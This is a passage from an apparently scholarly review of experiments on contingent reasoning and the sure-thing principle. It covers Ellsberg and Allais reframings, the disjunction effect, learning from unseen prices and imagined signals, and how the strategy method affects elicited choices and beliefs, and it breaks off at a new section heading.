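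The evidence from advice is mostly correlational. Participants wrote their advice after making their choices, and to keep it short they may have left out outcomes they had considered. Still, the advice somewhat predicted later choices. Participants next played ten rounds of the version they had not yet seen, in which the low offer was always best. Those who had mentioned all four outcomes were 13 percentage points more likely to make the low offer consistently, even after adjusting for their earlier success.

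Eighty-one new participants each read five pieces of advice before playing, and in both versions at least 95 percent of them saw a piece that mentioned all four outcomes. With two known firms, 72.5 percent of the readers maximised, compared with 41.5 percent of those who played without advice. With the uncertain firm, only 24.4 percent of the readers did, close to the 19.7 percent without advice. The groups had only about 40 members each, and the experimenters had not matched the quality of the advice. But if people failed only because some outcomes never occurred to them, reading about those outcomes should have helped more with the uncertain firm. The hints in the committee experiment had a similarly weak effect on people who already knew the fact they needed.

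### Guessing the colour of a box

Martínez-Marquina and colleagues repeated the comparison with a problem in which the cases are not equally likely. There are ten boxes, for example six green and four red. A participant divides 100 tickets between green and red, and the colour of one ticket drawn at random becomes her guess. In the probabilistic version, the computer picks one box at random, and she wins $10 if her guess matches its colour. In the deterministic version, her guess applies to all ten boxes, and she earns $1 for each match.

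She should make every ticket green, which gives her a 60 percent chance of winning in the probabilistic version and a certain $6 in the deterministic one. Many people instead choose 60 green tickets and 40 red ones, which psychologists call probability matching. Their chance of winning is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent. A taste for risk cannot justify this in the probabilistic version, because matching lowers the chance of winning without changing the prize.

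Of the 533 participants, 266 played the deterministic version and 267 the probabilistic one. The share who gave the best answer in each of the last five problems was about 10 percentage points higher in the deterministic version, an increase of roughly a third. The share who consistently matched the proportions was about 8 points lower. The effect was much smaller than with the firms. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues had expected a smaller effect because people tend to avoid extreme answers, such as 100 tickets of one colour, and because drawing a ticket introduces some chance into the deterministic version too.

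### How much of this is contingent reasoning

When Esponda and Vespa reworded the committee vote, the voter remained as uncertain as before. The deterministic version with two known firms is a different problem, as Martínez-Marquina and colleagues themselves stress. The buyer there adds a gain to a loss, whereas a buyer facing one uncertain firm has to weigh the gain against the loss by how likely each is, and may still hope to be lucky. The 22-point difference between the versions therefore includes the effect of anything that makes a gamble harder to judge than a sum. Niederle and Vespa still count the improvement as evidence of a failure of contingent thinking, because the buyer must work out her profit at both values in either version. This is a fair reading, though the evidence for it is less direct than in the committee vote.

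Martínez-Marquina and colleagues describe, but did not run, a treatment that would come closer to a pure rewording. A buyer would make one offer to both firms, and a random draw would decide which firm counted for payment. The gamble would be the same as the original, but the buyer might begin by thinking about both firms as if they were certain.

The division into two halves also has a limit. Uncertainty requires at least two possible cases, so no experiment can add it while keeping a single case. The second half therefore measures how much uncertainty hurts people who already have two values to deal with, and that effect may be a different size in a problem with ten values.

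Many people also make errors when there is no uncertainty. More than half of the participants failed to maximise with two known firms, and over a third failed with one. Brocas and Carrillo (2022), in *Adverse Selection and Contingent Reasoning in Preadolescents and Teenagers*, argue that the deterministic version still requires contingent reasoning. A buyer has to work out which offers each seller would accept, choose the cheapest of them, and then consider what she would have earned from the other price. On this view, "computational complexity" is a misleading name for the difficulty that remains under certainty, because much of it is contingent reasoning.

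Their experiment used a version with very easy arithmetic. Two robots each own a treasure chest with two compartments, but only the player has the key to the lower one. A robot sells its chest for any offer that covers the points in the upper compartment, and the player must make both robots the same offer. Suppose the upper compartments hold 10 and 20 points and each lower one holds 6. An offer of 10 buys the first chest and earns 6. An offer of 20 buys both, but loses 4 on the first and gains 6 on the second, for a total of 2.

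Brocas and Carrillo gave 12 such problems to 261 pupils aged 11 to 17 at a private school in Los Angeles and to 71 undergraduates. Even among the youngest, about three-quarters offered one of the two sensible prices almost every time. Choosing correctly between the two prices was harder. Allowing for a couple of slips, the share who did so consistently rose from 11 percent in the sixth and seventh grades to 50 percent in the eleventh, and was 70 percent among the undergraduates. Pupils with better working memory, measured by how well they could repeat digits backwards, did better than others of the same age. Poor arithmetic probably explains few of the errors, because the screen showed the total in each chest and nobody had to multiply.

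Players saw their profit from each robot after every round, but hardly anyone improved. This may be partly because the worse of the two sensible prices in these problems still earned something, as in the example above, so players had little reason to suspect a mistake.

Niederle and Vespa cite this study as confirming that removing uncertainty helps, but the support is modest. The paid rounds had no uncertain version, so the only comparison comes from two unpaid questions at the end. In one, the player faced both robots, and in the other, the player faced a single robot without knowing which. Of all participants, 14.5 percent were right only in the certain version and 8.4 percent only in the uncertain one, a net advantage of about six points for the certain version. By then everyone had practised the certain version, which may have narrowed the gap. Uncertainty had a larger effect on confidence.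 Among participants who answered both questions correctly, 79 percent were sure they had made the best offer to the two robots, but only 48 percent were sure when they did not know which robot they faced.

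## Setting aside cases in which the choice makes no difference

The buyer of a firm of unknown value has to weigh every case, but someone choosing between two bets can often ignore some cases because both bets pay the same in them. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, called the rule of ignoring such cases the sure-thing principle.

Let *f* and *g* be two bets, and let *A* be the set of states in which they pay different amounts. If a person would choose *f* over *g* when she knows that the true state is in *A*, the principle requires her to choose *f* even when she does not know this. In a passage that Esponda and Vespa quote, Savage wrote that he knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance", except perhaps the assumption that people can rank their options.

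For someone who maximises her expected payoff, the principle follows from the formula in the first section. It does not mention probabilities, so it also applies to someone who has no idea how likely *A* is. A broader version covers choices that matter in every state. Someone who would choose *x* after learning that an event had happened, and also after learning that it had not, should choose *x* before learning which.

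### Choosing before and after the result

*The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992) tested the broader version with a bet that offered an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. People imagined that they had played once and could play again. *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects* (Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang, 2006) reports that 69 percent chose to play again after a win and 59 percent after a loss, but only 36 percent when they did not know whether they had won the first round.

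If people had thought through both results, the last figure should have fallen between the other two. Tversky and Shafir suggest that a person may have one reason to play after a win and another after a loss. Someone who has won can afford to lose, for example, while someone who has lost may want her money back. Before she knows the result, neither reason clearly applies, and she declines. In support, they found that people obeyed the principle once they were aware of what they would choose after each result. Busemeyer and colleagues point out that random guessing by confused people would not explain the pattern, since it would move the share towards 50 percent and not below it. The result itself is less secure, however, because a close replication in a later online study with 890 participants found only a weak effect for this bet, which could have been due to chance.

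Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, found a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or compete. In a typical version, a player earns 10 by competing and 5 by cooperating if the opponent competes, and 25 by competing and 20 by cooperating if the opponent cooperates. Competing earns 5 more in either case, though both players earn more if both cooperate than if both compete. When players learned that their opponent had competed, 97 percent competed, and when they learned that the opponent had cooperated, 84 percent did. When they did not know the opponent's move, only 63 percent competed.

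Shafir and Tversky thought that some players cooperated out of "quasi-magical thinking". A player who expects her opponent to reason as she does may feel that her own cooperation makes his more likely, and this feeling disappears once she knows his move. Generosity is another possible reason to cooperate. Busemeyer and colleagues had 88 students play against computers and told them so. The shares who competed were 91, 84 and 66 percent, close to the original ones. In *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy asked players how much they valued each outcome and what they expected others to do, and found that many who cooperated knew they would get an outcome they liked less.

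Players do not have to learn their opponent's move for the effect to appear. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, asked some players to predict the other player's move before choosing their own. Averaged over two versions of the dilemma, 67 percent of those who predicted competition competed, compared with 32 percent of those who predicted cooperation and 30 percent of those who made no prediction. Being asked to predict gave players no new information, yet it made them compete more often. The size of the increase depends on how many players predicted each move, and Busemeyer and colleagues regard the violation as minor. Croson also found the effect in a game that was not a dilemma.

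### The same bet described in two ways

Telling a player what her opponent has done changes how she sees the problem, but it also removes her uncertainty and lets her reward or punish a known act. Esponda and Vespa avoided these other effects by changing only the description of the problem. They tested the committee vote and four other problems in which the choice affects the payoff only in some states. The standard presentation gave each problem in its usual form, while the contingent presentation asked people to choose only for the states where their choice mattered.

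Of the study's 1,164 participants, 742 saw one version of one problem. The 131 people who saw both versions of the committee vote also saw both versions of the other four problems.

One problem came from Daniel Ellsberg's work of 1961. A jar holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. A participant answers two questions, each about a ball drawn at random:

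| | Red | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question: bet on red or blue | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| First question: bet on yellow or blue | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Second question: bet on red | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Second question: bet on yellow | $0 | $10 | $0 |

The most common answers are "yellow or blue" and then "red". Both bets have known odds, 60 in 90 and 30 in 90, but no estimate of the number of yellow balls justifies choosing both. If there are *y* yellow balls, "red or blue" wins with 90 − *y* balls and "yellow or blue" wins with 60, so the first answer makes sense only if *y* is above 30, while the second makes sense only if *y* is below 30.

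In both questions, a blue ball pays the same whichever bet she chose, so only red and yellow should matter. The two questions then look identical. Savage's formal postulate, which Esponda and Vespa call separability, rules out a reversal between them. It combines the sure-thing principle with a second requirement, that her choice for when the ball is red or yellow should not depend on what a blue ball would pay. Someone who reverses her choice has violated at least one of the two. Most experiments record only the reversal, so they don't show which requirement she violated.

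In the contingent version of the first question, participants were told that they would get $10 if the ball was blue and were asked to choose between red and yellow in case it was not. With the standard presentation, 57.7 percent of participants gave inconsistent answers to the two questions, and 50.9 percent gave the typical pair. With the contingent presentation, 27.8 percent were inconsistent, and the share betting on red in the first question rose from 25.4 to 52.4 percent.

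Niederle and Vespa report that, of the 131 people who saw both versions, 42 percent changed their answer to the first question and 72.5 percent changed at least one of their two answers. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because someone who tossed a coin for every answer would change at least one of the two 75 percent of the time. The comparison between separate groups is better evidence, because coin tossing would make half of each group inconsistent, whereas the contingent presentation reduced the inconsistent share to little more than a quarter.

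### Millions for certain

Maurice Allais described a similar reversal in 1953, using stated odds. Esponda and Vespa used a jar with one red ball, ten yellow and 89 blue, and asked participants to imagine prizes in millions of dollars:

| | Red (1) | Yellow (10) | Blue (89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question: safer bet | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First question: riskier bet | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Second question: safer bet | 100 | 100 | 0 |
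| Second question: riskier bet | 0 | 500 | 0 |

The paradox is that many people take the safer bet in the first question, where it guarantees $100 million, and the riskier one in the second. If *u* measures how much a person values each prize, an expected-utility maximiser prefers the safer bet when 0.11 *u*(100) exceeds 0.10 *u*(500) + 0.01 *u*(0). The condition is the same in both questions because, within each question, the two bets pay the same amount if one of the 89 blue balls is drawn.

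Here the contingent presentation did not make people more consistent. In the standard presentation, 19.1 percent reversed their choice, compared with 28.6 percent in the contingent one, a difference that could be due to chance. But people did choose differently, which a count of reversals alone would not show. In the second question, the share taking the safer bet rose from 28.6 to 50.8 percent. In a version with real prizes of $10 and $20, that share also rose, from 29.3 to 60 percent, while about 40 percent of participants reversed their choice in each presentation.

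Among the 131 people who saw both presentations, 19.9 percent went from inconsistent to consistent and 10.7 percent went the other way. The total, 30.6 percent, is a minimum for the share who violated the sure-thing principle, since someone could change both answers and remain as consistent as before. Esponda and Vespa stress that 57 percent of inconsistent people switched, compared with 17 percent of consistent people. That comparison proves little, because about three-quarters of the group were consistent in the contingent presentation, so a gap of this kind would appear even if people's answers in the two presentations were unrelated.

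A second Allais problem uses two jars. One holds 12 red, 3 yellow and 85 blue balls, and the other holds 80 red and 20 yellow. With each jar, a participant chooses between $4 for a red or yellow ball and $5.30 for a red ball only. Once she sets the blue balls aside, 80 percent of the balls left in each jar are red, so she faces the same choice twice. But many people take the $5.30 bet with the first jar and the certain $4 with the second. Half the participants chose inconsistently in the standard presentation, compared with 25.4 percent in the contingent one.

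### An auction with one relevant rival bid

In the auction problem, each participant bid against a computer that was equally likely to bid $0.50, $4.50 or $8.50. Participants could bid any whole number of dollars from 1 to 8. Those who won received $5.50 and paid the computer's bid, and those who lost received $3. The instructions described these rules without mentioning an auction, in case participants confused it with the kind in which winners pay their own bids.

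If the rival bids $0.50, she wins with any bid and ends up with $5. If the rival bids $8.50, she always loses and ends up with $3. Her bid matters only if the rival bids $4.50, when a bid of $5 or more wins and leaves her with $1, while a bid of $4 or less loses and leaves her with $3. In the standard presentation, 32.3 percent of participants bid too high. When participants chose a bid only for the case in which the rival bid $4.50, without knowing whether the rival had done so, 12.9 percent bid too high.

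This is stronger evidence about overbidding than the gap between sealed-bid and clock auctions, because only the description differed. The results for the four problems, leaving out the committee vote, were:

| Problem | Anomaly | Standard | Contingent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg | inconsistent bets | 57.7% | 27.8% |
| Allais, prizes in millions | inconsistent bets | 19.1% | 28.6% |
| Allais, $4 or $5.30 | inconsistent bets | 50.0% | 25.4% |
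| Auction | bidding too high | 32.3% | 12.9% |

Another 101 participants saw the contingent presentations first. The share who still violated the sure-thing principle ranged from 20.8 percent in the auction to 69.3 percent in the Ellsberg problem, though some of the other differences became smaller. Seeing the helpful description first did not reliably lead people to apply the same reasoning to the ordinary one.

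A longer experiment with 119 people used several versions of each problem, so it could test whether the same people erred throughout. In the contingent presentation, people who were consistent in the Ellsberg problem tended to be consistent in the first Allais problem too (correlation 0.48), and those who bid well in the auction tended to do well in the committee vote and the second Allais problem. Esponda and Vespa found no such pattern in the standard presentation, and infer that the usual experiments give a misleading picture of what people want. The estimates are rough, though. In the standard presentation, the correlation between the Ellsberg and first Allais problems was −0.56, which was still not statistically distinguishable from zero.

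### Why the description matters

The 71 students who learned when their vote would matter, but did not have to imagine being in that case, got the same limited help with the Ellsberg questions. For the first question, the instructions listed what each bet would pay for each colour and added that a blue ball paid $10 whichever bet they chose. The students then made an ordinary choice between the two bets.

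With this presentation, 43.7 percent of students gave inconsistent answers to the Ellsberg questions, compared with 57.7 percent under the standard presentation and 27.8 percent under the contingent one. The difference from the contingent presentation was statistically significant, but the difference from the standard one could be due to chance. Esponda and Vespa conclude that, as in the committee vote, most of the improvement comes from asking people to imagine the relevant case. The Ellsberg evidence for this is weaker. Pointing out the payoffs closed less than a fifth of the gap between the standard and contingent presentations in the vote, but 14 of 30 percentage points in the Ellsberg problem. It may therefore account for nearly half the improvement there, though 71 students are too few to be sure.

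### A mistake or a preference

Economists usually explain the Ellsberg choices as ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unknown odds. If they are right, someone who bets on "yellow or blue" and then on "red" has made no mistake, because she has chosen known odds both times.

This defence does not work for the auction, because nobody who wants money prefers $1 to $3. Among people who saw both presentations, only about 2 percent of those who bid correctly in the standard presentation bid too high in the contingent one. The Ellsberg bets have no correct answer of this kind, and people moved in both directions. In the contingent presentation, 36.6 percent became consistent and 13 percent became inconsistent.

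Esponda and Vespa reply that the contingent presentation leaves the bets unchanged. A participant who wants known odds can still remember that a blue ball pays $10 and choose yellow, which gives her 60 winning balls in 90. Many people who chose that bet in the standard presentation no longer chose it in the contingent one. This suggests to Esponda and Vespa that these people had found it hard to think about the separate cases, and had not deliberately avoided doing so. The researchers accept that thinking this way may take effort, and that some people may reasonably decide not to make it.

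Their reply is persuasive only if people keep the whole bet in mind. Suppose a participant follows the contingent presentation and imagines that the ball is not blue. With *y* yellow balls, the chance of red is then 30/(30 + *y*), which could be anywhere from one-third to 1. The chance of yellow is also unknown. Someone who dislikes unknown odds no longer sees a bet with known odds, so she may choose differently. If she does, she violates the sure-thing principle, but we can't tell from the experiment which of her two choices she would stand by.

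One way to find out is to ask people whether they want to obey such principles. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this for six rules about bets with known odds. They explained each rule with coloured circles and offered to use it to choose for the participant. For example, someone who accepted transitivity and chose *A* over *B* and *B* over *C* would automatically receive *A* in a choice between *A* and *C*. Participants then chose between bets that tempted them to break the rules. Finally, they saw any conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted, and could change either, both or neither.

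Participants accepted the rules about 85 percent of the time. They accepted deliberately unattractive opposites of the rules only about 10 percent of the time, so they were not just agreeing to whatever the experimenters offered. Yet those who accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who did not accept it. When participants saw that their bets conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the bets to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 percent, and left the conflict unresolved in just over a third.

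These averages combine rules that people may regard very differently. The rule closest to the Ellsberg and first Allais problems is branch independence: if two bets share a part that pays the same, replacing that part in both bets should not change the choice. The second Allais problem tests a related rule called independence. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data rule by rule to test whether participants were more willing to revise their bets to fit a genuine rule than to fit its opposite. They found robust evidence of this only for transitivity and for the rule that removing an option a person did not choose should not change their choice. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the finding for the rule about removing options, with smaller effects. They found no evidence that people regarded violations of independence or branch independence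 as mistakes.

This weakens the case for treating the Allais reversals as errors, but it does not show that people intend them. Someone who cannot see how a rule applies to her bets has no reason to revise her choices. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people have more trouble recognising violations of the more complicated rules. They also cite experiments by Slovic and Tversky (1974) and Humphrey and Kruse (2024) in which people kept violating independence after reading Savage's arguments for it.

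*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) examines unknown odds, which Nielsen and Rehbeck did not study, and it too reports that some people came to see their own choices as mistakes after reflection. Niederle and Vespa wrote in 2023 that nobody had directly tested whether people want to follow the sure-thing principle. Until someone does, the Ellsberg results show that the description changes many people's choices, but not that people really want the contingent choice.

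### What salience theory explains

Salience theory, which Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer proposed in 2012, is another explanation of the Allais reversals. It assumes that people give extra weight to the states in which their options' payoffs contrast most. Suppose a separate draw decides each bet, instead of one ball deciding both. In the first Allais question, the safer bet always pays $100 million, and the chance of getting nothing from the riskier bet may stand out more. In the second, the chance of winning $500 million with the riskier bet while the other pays nothing may stand out. A person who focuses on these contrasts will choose the safer bet in the first question and the riskier bet in the second.

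When one ball decides both bets and a table shows the payoffs for each colour, a blue ball produces no contrast between the bets' payoffs in either question, so the theory predicts few reversals. Bordalo and his co-authors found far fewer reversals in this format, and Esponda and Vespa, who also used it, found a reversal rate of only 19.1 percent. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* points to evidence that theories of this type explain more when people can easily see which payoffs of their options occur together.

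The theory does not explain why the contingent presentation changes people's choices. Both presentations have the same states and payoffs, and therefore the same contrasts, so a person who already gives no weight to the blue balls should choose the same bet in each. Yet the share taking the safer bet in the second Allais question rose by 22 percentage points. The theory also cannot explain overbidding in the auction. The payoffs differ only when the rival bid is $4.50, so a bidder who knew all the payoffs and focused on the contrast between them would compare $3 with $1 and bid low.

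## Drawing inferences from events that have not yet happened

In the committee vote, unlike in the auction and the bets just described, people could learn something from the case they were asked to imagine, because a disagreement between the computers revealed the ball's colour. Most students worked out the colour when they saw a disagreement, but few did when they had to imagine one. Experiments with prices, coloured balls and public goods have since measured this difference more closely.

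### One calculation for two questions

Suppose bag A holds 76 blue balls and 4 orange ones, while bag B holds 24 blue balls and 56 orange ones. A computer tosses a fair coin to pick a bag and draws one ball from it. Each of the 160 balls is equally likely to come up. Of the 100 blue balls, 76 are in bag A, so a blue ball means a 76 percent chance that the computer picked A. Only 4 of the 60 orange balls are in A, so an orange ball means a chance of about 7 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same result for a blue ball:

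P(A | blue) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.76.

The calculation is the same before and after the draw, so a Bayesian, someone who follows Bayes' rule, gives the same answer to "What would you believe if the ball were blue?" and "The ball is blue, so what do you believe?"

The two possible beliefs after the draw must also average out to the starting belief. Blue comes up 62.5 percent of the time, and 0.625 × 76 + 0.375 × 6.7 is 50 percent, the chance of bag A before the draw. It is therefore inconsistent to believe that both a blue ball and an orange ball would make bag A more likely.

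### Trading before and after seeing the price

*Learning from Unrealized versus Realized Prices* (Ngangoué and Weizsäcker, 2021) tests whether traders learn as much from a price they have to imagine as from one they can see. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 40 or 220, with equal probability. Two traders each receive a private signal between 0 and 1, and high signals are more common when the asset is worth 220. Without other information, a trader's signal equals the probability that the asset is worth 220, so a trader with a signal of 0.6 should expect it to be worth 148 on average.

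The first trader faces a random price between 40 and 220. He names a limit, buys if the price is no higher than his limit, and otherwise sells. If he bought, the second trader's price is halfway between the first price and 220, and if he sold, it is halfway between the first price and 40. When the first price is 130, for example, the second is either 175 or 85. The second trader knows this rule, so she can tell from her price whether he bought, and his buying suggests that he had a good signal.

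If her own signal is 0.6, the two prices should lead her to these conclusions:

| Her price | Value from her signal alone | Value from signal and price | Choice if she ignores what the price reveals | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 148 | 100 | buy | buy |
| 175 | 148 | 187 | sell | buy |

The figure of 187 comes from combining the two clues. If the first trader chose sensibly, his purchase makes it three times as likely that the asset is worth 220 as that it is worth 40. Her signal multiplies those odds by 1.5, making them 4.5 to 1, which is about an 82 percent chance that the asset is worth 220. In theory, the price already reflects everything his choice reveals, so at either price she should buy if her signal is above 0.5 and sell if it is below. A trader who learns nothing from the price will instead tend to buy when it is low and sell when it is high.

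Some second traders saw their price and then chose whether to buy or sell. Others named a limit before they knew which of the two prices they would face. Those who named a limit could also reverse their limit order, so that they sold at low prices and bought at high ones. Both groups therefore had the same plans available, with the same payoffs from each.

Ngangoué and Weizsäcker's 2018 working paper gives detailed results for 144 students in Berlin, half of whom were second traders. The students played 20 rounds and learned the asset's value after each. Because first traders did not always choose as theory predicts, the researchers calculated the best reply to their actual choices. They looked at the decisions, about one in six, in which this reply differed from the uninformed choice, which is the choice of someone who ignored the information in the price. Traders who had not seen the price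 made the uninformed choice in 38 percent of these decisions, compared with 19 percent for traders who had seen it. Neither group improved with practice.

The difference is clearest among traders whose own signals, between 0.4 and 0.6, gave them little information. In theory they should buy about half the time at any price. When they couldn't see the price, they bought 68 percent of the time if it turned out to be low and 28 percent if it turned out to be high. When they could see it, they bought 37 percent of the time at a low price and 48 percent at a high one.

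Two further versions of the experiment rule out some other explanations. In one, second traders had much weaker signals than first traders, which gave them more reason to pay attention to the price. In the other, there was no first trader, and a market maker with an additional signal set the price.

| Version | Uninformed choices, price unseen | Uninformed choices, price seen |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 38% | 19% |
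| Second trader has a weak signal | 44% | 22% |
| No first trader | 45% | 18% |

The gap is at least as large when there is no other trader, so doubts about that trader's behavior cannot explain it. Having good enough signals of their own was also not the only reason people overlooked the price.

These percentages probably overstate how much traders learned from unseen prices. Someone who trusts her own signal too much will also buy at a high price when that signal is good, and so make the right choice for the wrong reason. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker therefore estimated how much weight traders gave to each clue, where 1 is correct and 0 means ignoring it. Across the three versions, the weight on the price's information was 0.60 when traders had not seen the price and 1.85 when they had. If a price should triple the odds that the asset is valuable, a weight of 0.60 does not quite double them,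 while a weight of 1.85 multiplies them by more than seven. The evidence that the first weight is below 1 is fairly weak (p = 0.09), but traders clearly responded much more to prices they had seen, and in fact responded too much.

A trader who names a limit also has to think about two prices, while one who sees the price has to think about only one. To separate this from the effect of not having seen the price, the researchers ran another version with 62 new participants. They showed each second trader one of the two possible prices and asked what she would do if it occurred. Her answer counted only if it did. Second traders in this group made the uninformed choice 28 percent of the time, about midway between the other groups. This suggests that about half the gap comes from having two prices to consider and half from having to imagine the price, though the evidence for the effect of imagining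 is weaker (p = 0.08 in a one-sided test).

This could also affect other traders. People who buy at low prices and sell at high ones push the price back towards the middle, so it reveals less of what they know. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker calculated what a market maker would charge a third trader after seeing the first two trade. That price would explain 27 percent of the variation in the asset's value when second traders had seen their price, and 21 percent when they had not. The second traders' own profits differed little between the two cases.

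### Believing before and after seeing the ball

A trader has to form a belief and choose an action. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) studied only beliefs, using bags like those described above. They recruited 450 people in Britain through an online platform and gave each person ten problems with different mixes of balls. Participants knew what both bags contained and reported how likely the computer was to have picked each bag. More accurate reports gave them a better chance of a £2 bonus.

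Participants were divided equally into three groups. The first saw the ball and then reported a belief. The second reported a belief for each colour, on the same screen, before seeing the ball. The third also reported a belief before seeing the ball, but for only one colour, chosen at random. Comparing the third group with the first isolates what Aina and colleagues call hypothetical thinking, or learning from something not yet observed. Comparing the third with the second shows the effect of "contrast reasoning", or considering the possible signals side by side.

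People who saw the ball were off by an average of 7.2 percentage points from the correct answer. The other two groups made larger errors:

| Task before seeing the ball | Added error, all problems | Mirror-image bags | Other bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief for one colour | 4.0 points | 4.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Belief for both colours | 2.4 points | 1.0 point | 3.3 points |

Imagining the ball increased the average error by more than half when people considered one colour, and by a third when they considered both. In four of the ten problems, the bags were mirror images, with blue balls as common in one as orange balls were in the other. In those four, considering both colours removed most of the increase in error, and the remaining one-point difference could be due to chance. In the other six, considering both colours made no detectable difference.

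With mirror-image bags, the answer for one colour also gives the answer for the other. If 70 percent of the balls in A and 30 percent of those in B are blue, a blue ball means a 70 percent chance of A and an orange ball means a 70 percent chance of B. People who see the questions together can check one answer against the other. This shortcut fails in the example with 76 and 24 blue balls, where a blue ball means a 76 percent chance of A but an orange ball means a 93 percent chance of B.

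Some participants used the shortcut even when the bags were not mirror images, giving the two chances as equal, to within a percentage point, in 14 percent of these pairs of answers. Aina and colleagues found that errors grew with the difference between the two signals' strengths only in the pairs with equal answers, and conclude that this mistake explains why comparing colours stops helping. The pattern is partly arithmetic, since two equal answers must be further from the truth as the correct answers move apart. It shows that the shortcut makes answers less accurate, but not that it accounts for all the help people failed to get from comparing colours.

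The abstract of the 2023 draft attributes the added error to hypothetical thinking, while the 2024 abstract also mentions the difficulty of comparing unequal signals. But the 2023 draft already reported that comparing colours helped only with mirror-image bags.

Most people in all three groups changed their beliefs too little. On a scale like the one for traders, where 1 is the correct weight, people gave the ball a weight of 0.76 after seeing it, 0.70 when they imagined both colours and 0.63 when they imagined one. Only the difference between 0.76 and 0.63 is statistically clear. People who imagined one colour were also the least consistent. In problems that appeared twice with the bags swapped, 14 percent of their pairs of answers implied that both colours made the same bag more likely, compared with 6 percent for people who saw the ball and 8 percent for those who imagined both colours.

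The third group had less incentive to try hard, because their answer counted only if the computer drew the colour they had been asked about, and otherwise they received a fixed £1. But they spent about as long on each problem as people who saw the ball (31 seconds compared with 27), which suggests that they did not simply pay less attention.

Before collecting the data, Aina and colleagues asked 38 academic economists to predict whether people who saw the ball before answering would be more accurate than people who answered for both colours in advance. Of the economists, 61 percent expected no significant difference, 37 percent expected answers given in advance to be more accurate, and only one expected them to be less accurate.

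### Contributing before and after other people

If people learn more from what they can see, a group might do better when its members act in turn and watch one another. But someone who will see other people's choices later also has to decide whether to wait for them. Calford and Cason (2024) studied this problem in *Contingent Reasoning and Dynamic Public Goods Provisions*.

Three players each hold a private number from 0 to 100, and the sum of their numbers is the value of a public good. Each player chooses either this good or a private one. A player who chooses the public good receives it only if at least one other player also chooses it, and otherwise gets the private good. Players who don't choose the public good can't benefit from it, so no one can free-ride.

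Suppose the private good has an expected value of 170. A player who draws no inference from the others' choices counts their numbers as 50 each, so she chooses the public good only if her own number is at least 70. But her choice matters only if at least one other player also chooses the public good, which players tend to do when their numbers are high. The formulas in Calford and Cason's (2023) *Online Appendix* show that, if everyone takes this into account, each player should choose the public good if her number is at least about 52.

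Cox, in *Cursed Beliefs with Common-Value Public Goods*, studied a similar problem in which players choose at the same time. In his model, players who rely only on their own information contribute too little, and contributions in his experiment fell short of the theoretical prediction.

In Calford and Cason's dynamic version, a player who does not choose the public good at first can choose it in a later stage, after seeing whether anyone else has. This reverses the inference she should make in the first stage. If another player chooses the public good right away, she can still join and receive it, so she loses nothing by waiting. Her early choice matters only if neither of the others chooses early, which suggests that their numbers are low. Solving the appendix's equations for the same private good gives a first-stage cutoff of about 73. If exactly one of the others then chooses the public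 good, the cutoff for joining in the second stage falls to about 56.

Theory therefore predicts fewer contributions in the dynamic version, but Calford and Cason did not find this. Their model allows for two kinds of error. Players may learn too little from others' choices, an error measured separately for choices they imagine and choices they have seen. They may also fail to realise that waiting will bring new information, and so treat the first stage as the whole game. When the researchers simulated a population in which everyone made this second error, the group received the public good more often, including when the private good was worth more.

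The individual estimates suggest several types of player. Some draw only part of the available inference, others learn more from past choices than from current or future ones, and others reason as the theory assumes. On a scale from 0 for full inference to 1 for none, one participant scored 0.56 for imagined choices and 0.07 for observed ones. Another scored 1 for both, and a third scored 0 for both. Many of the estimates are imprecise, so it is hard to say how common each type is. For example, one participant's score of 0.15 for imagined choices has a confidence interval that covers the whole scale.

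### Asking people what they would do

Experimenters often use the strategy method, in which participants say what they would do in every situation that could arise, and the experimenter carries out the answer for the situation that does. In direct play, participants respond only to what has already happened. The strategy method gives researchers more data, including answers for situations that occur rarely or never, such as a buyer's challenge to an honest seller.

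A person who reasons correctly and does not change her mind would give the same answers under both methods, but the trading and belief experiments show that real participants may not. Asking people about both colours before the draw is the strategy method applied to beliefs, and it increased their errors by a third. A researcher who uses it to find out how well people learn from information may therefore be measuring a difficulty that the question created. The added error was small with mirror-image bags. It may also shrink with practice, since the average error of people who answered for both colours fell by 0.3 percentage points a round, while people who saw the ball did not detectably improve.

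Aina and colleagues believe theirs is the first experiment to show that the choice of method affects reported beliefs. Earlier comparisons, which Brandts and Charness reviewed in 2011, concerned actions. Casari and Cason (2009), for example, found that the strategy method lowers measured trustworthiness. That difference could arise without faulty inference, because someone who has just been trusted may feel more grateful than someone who is only imagining it.

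Asking about one situation at a time does not reliably solve the problem. It helped the traders, who otherwise had to choose one limit to cover two prices. It did not help people guessing about the bags, who could already give a separate answer for each colour and compare them. With mirror-image bags, they did better when they answered for both colours together.

Hypothetical questions can also improve choices by pointing people to the case that matters, as they did when Esponda and Vespa asked voters what they would do if the computers disagreed. In the experiment with the bags, every question already named the colour to consider, so asking in advance gave no such help and made the task harder because people had to imagine the ball. The strategy method can therefore produce fewer errors than asking for a single choice in advance for all cases, but more than letting people wait and see what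 happens.

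## Separating the error from wrong beliefs about other players

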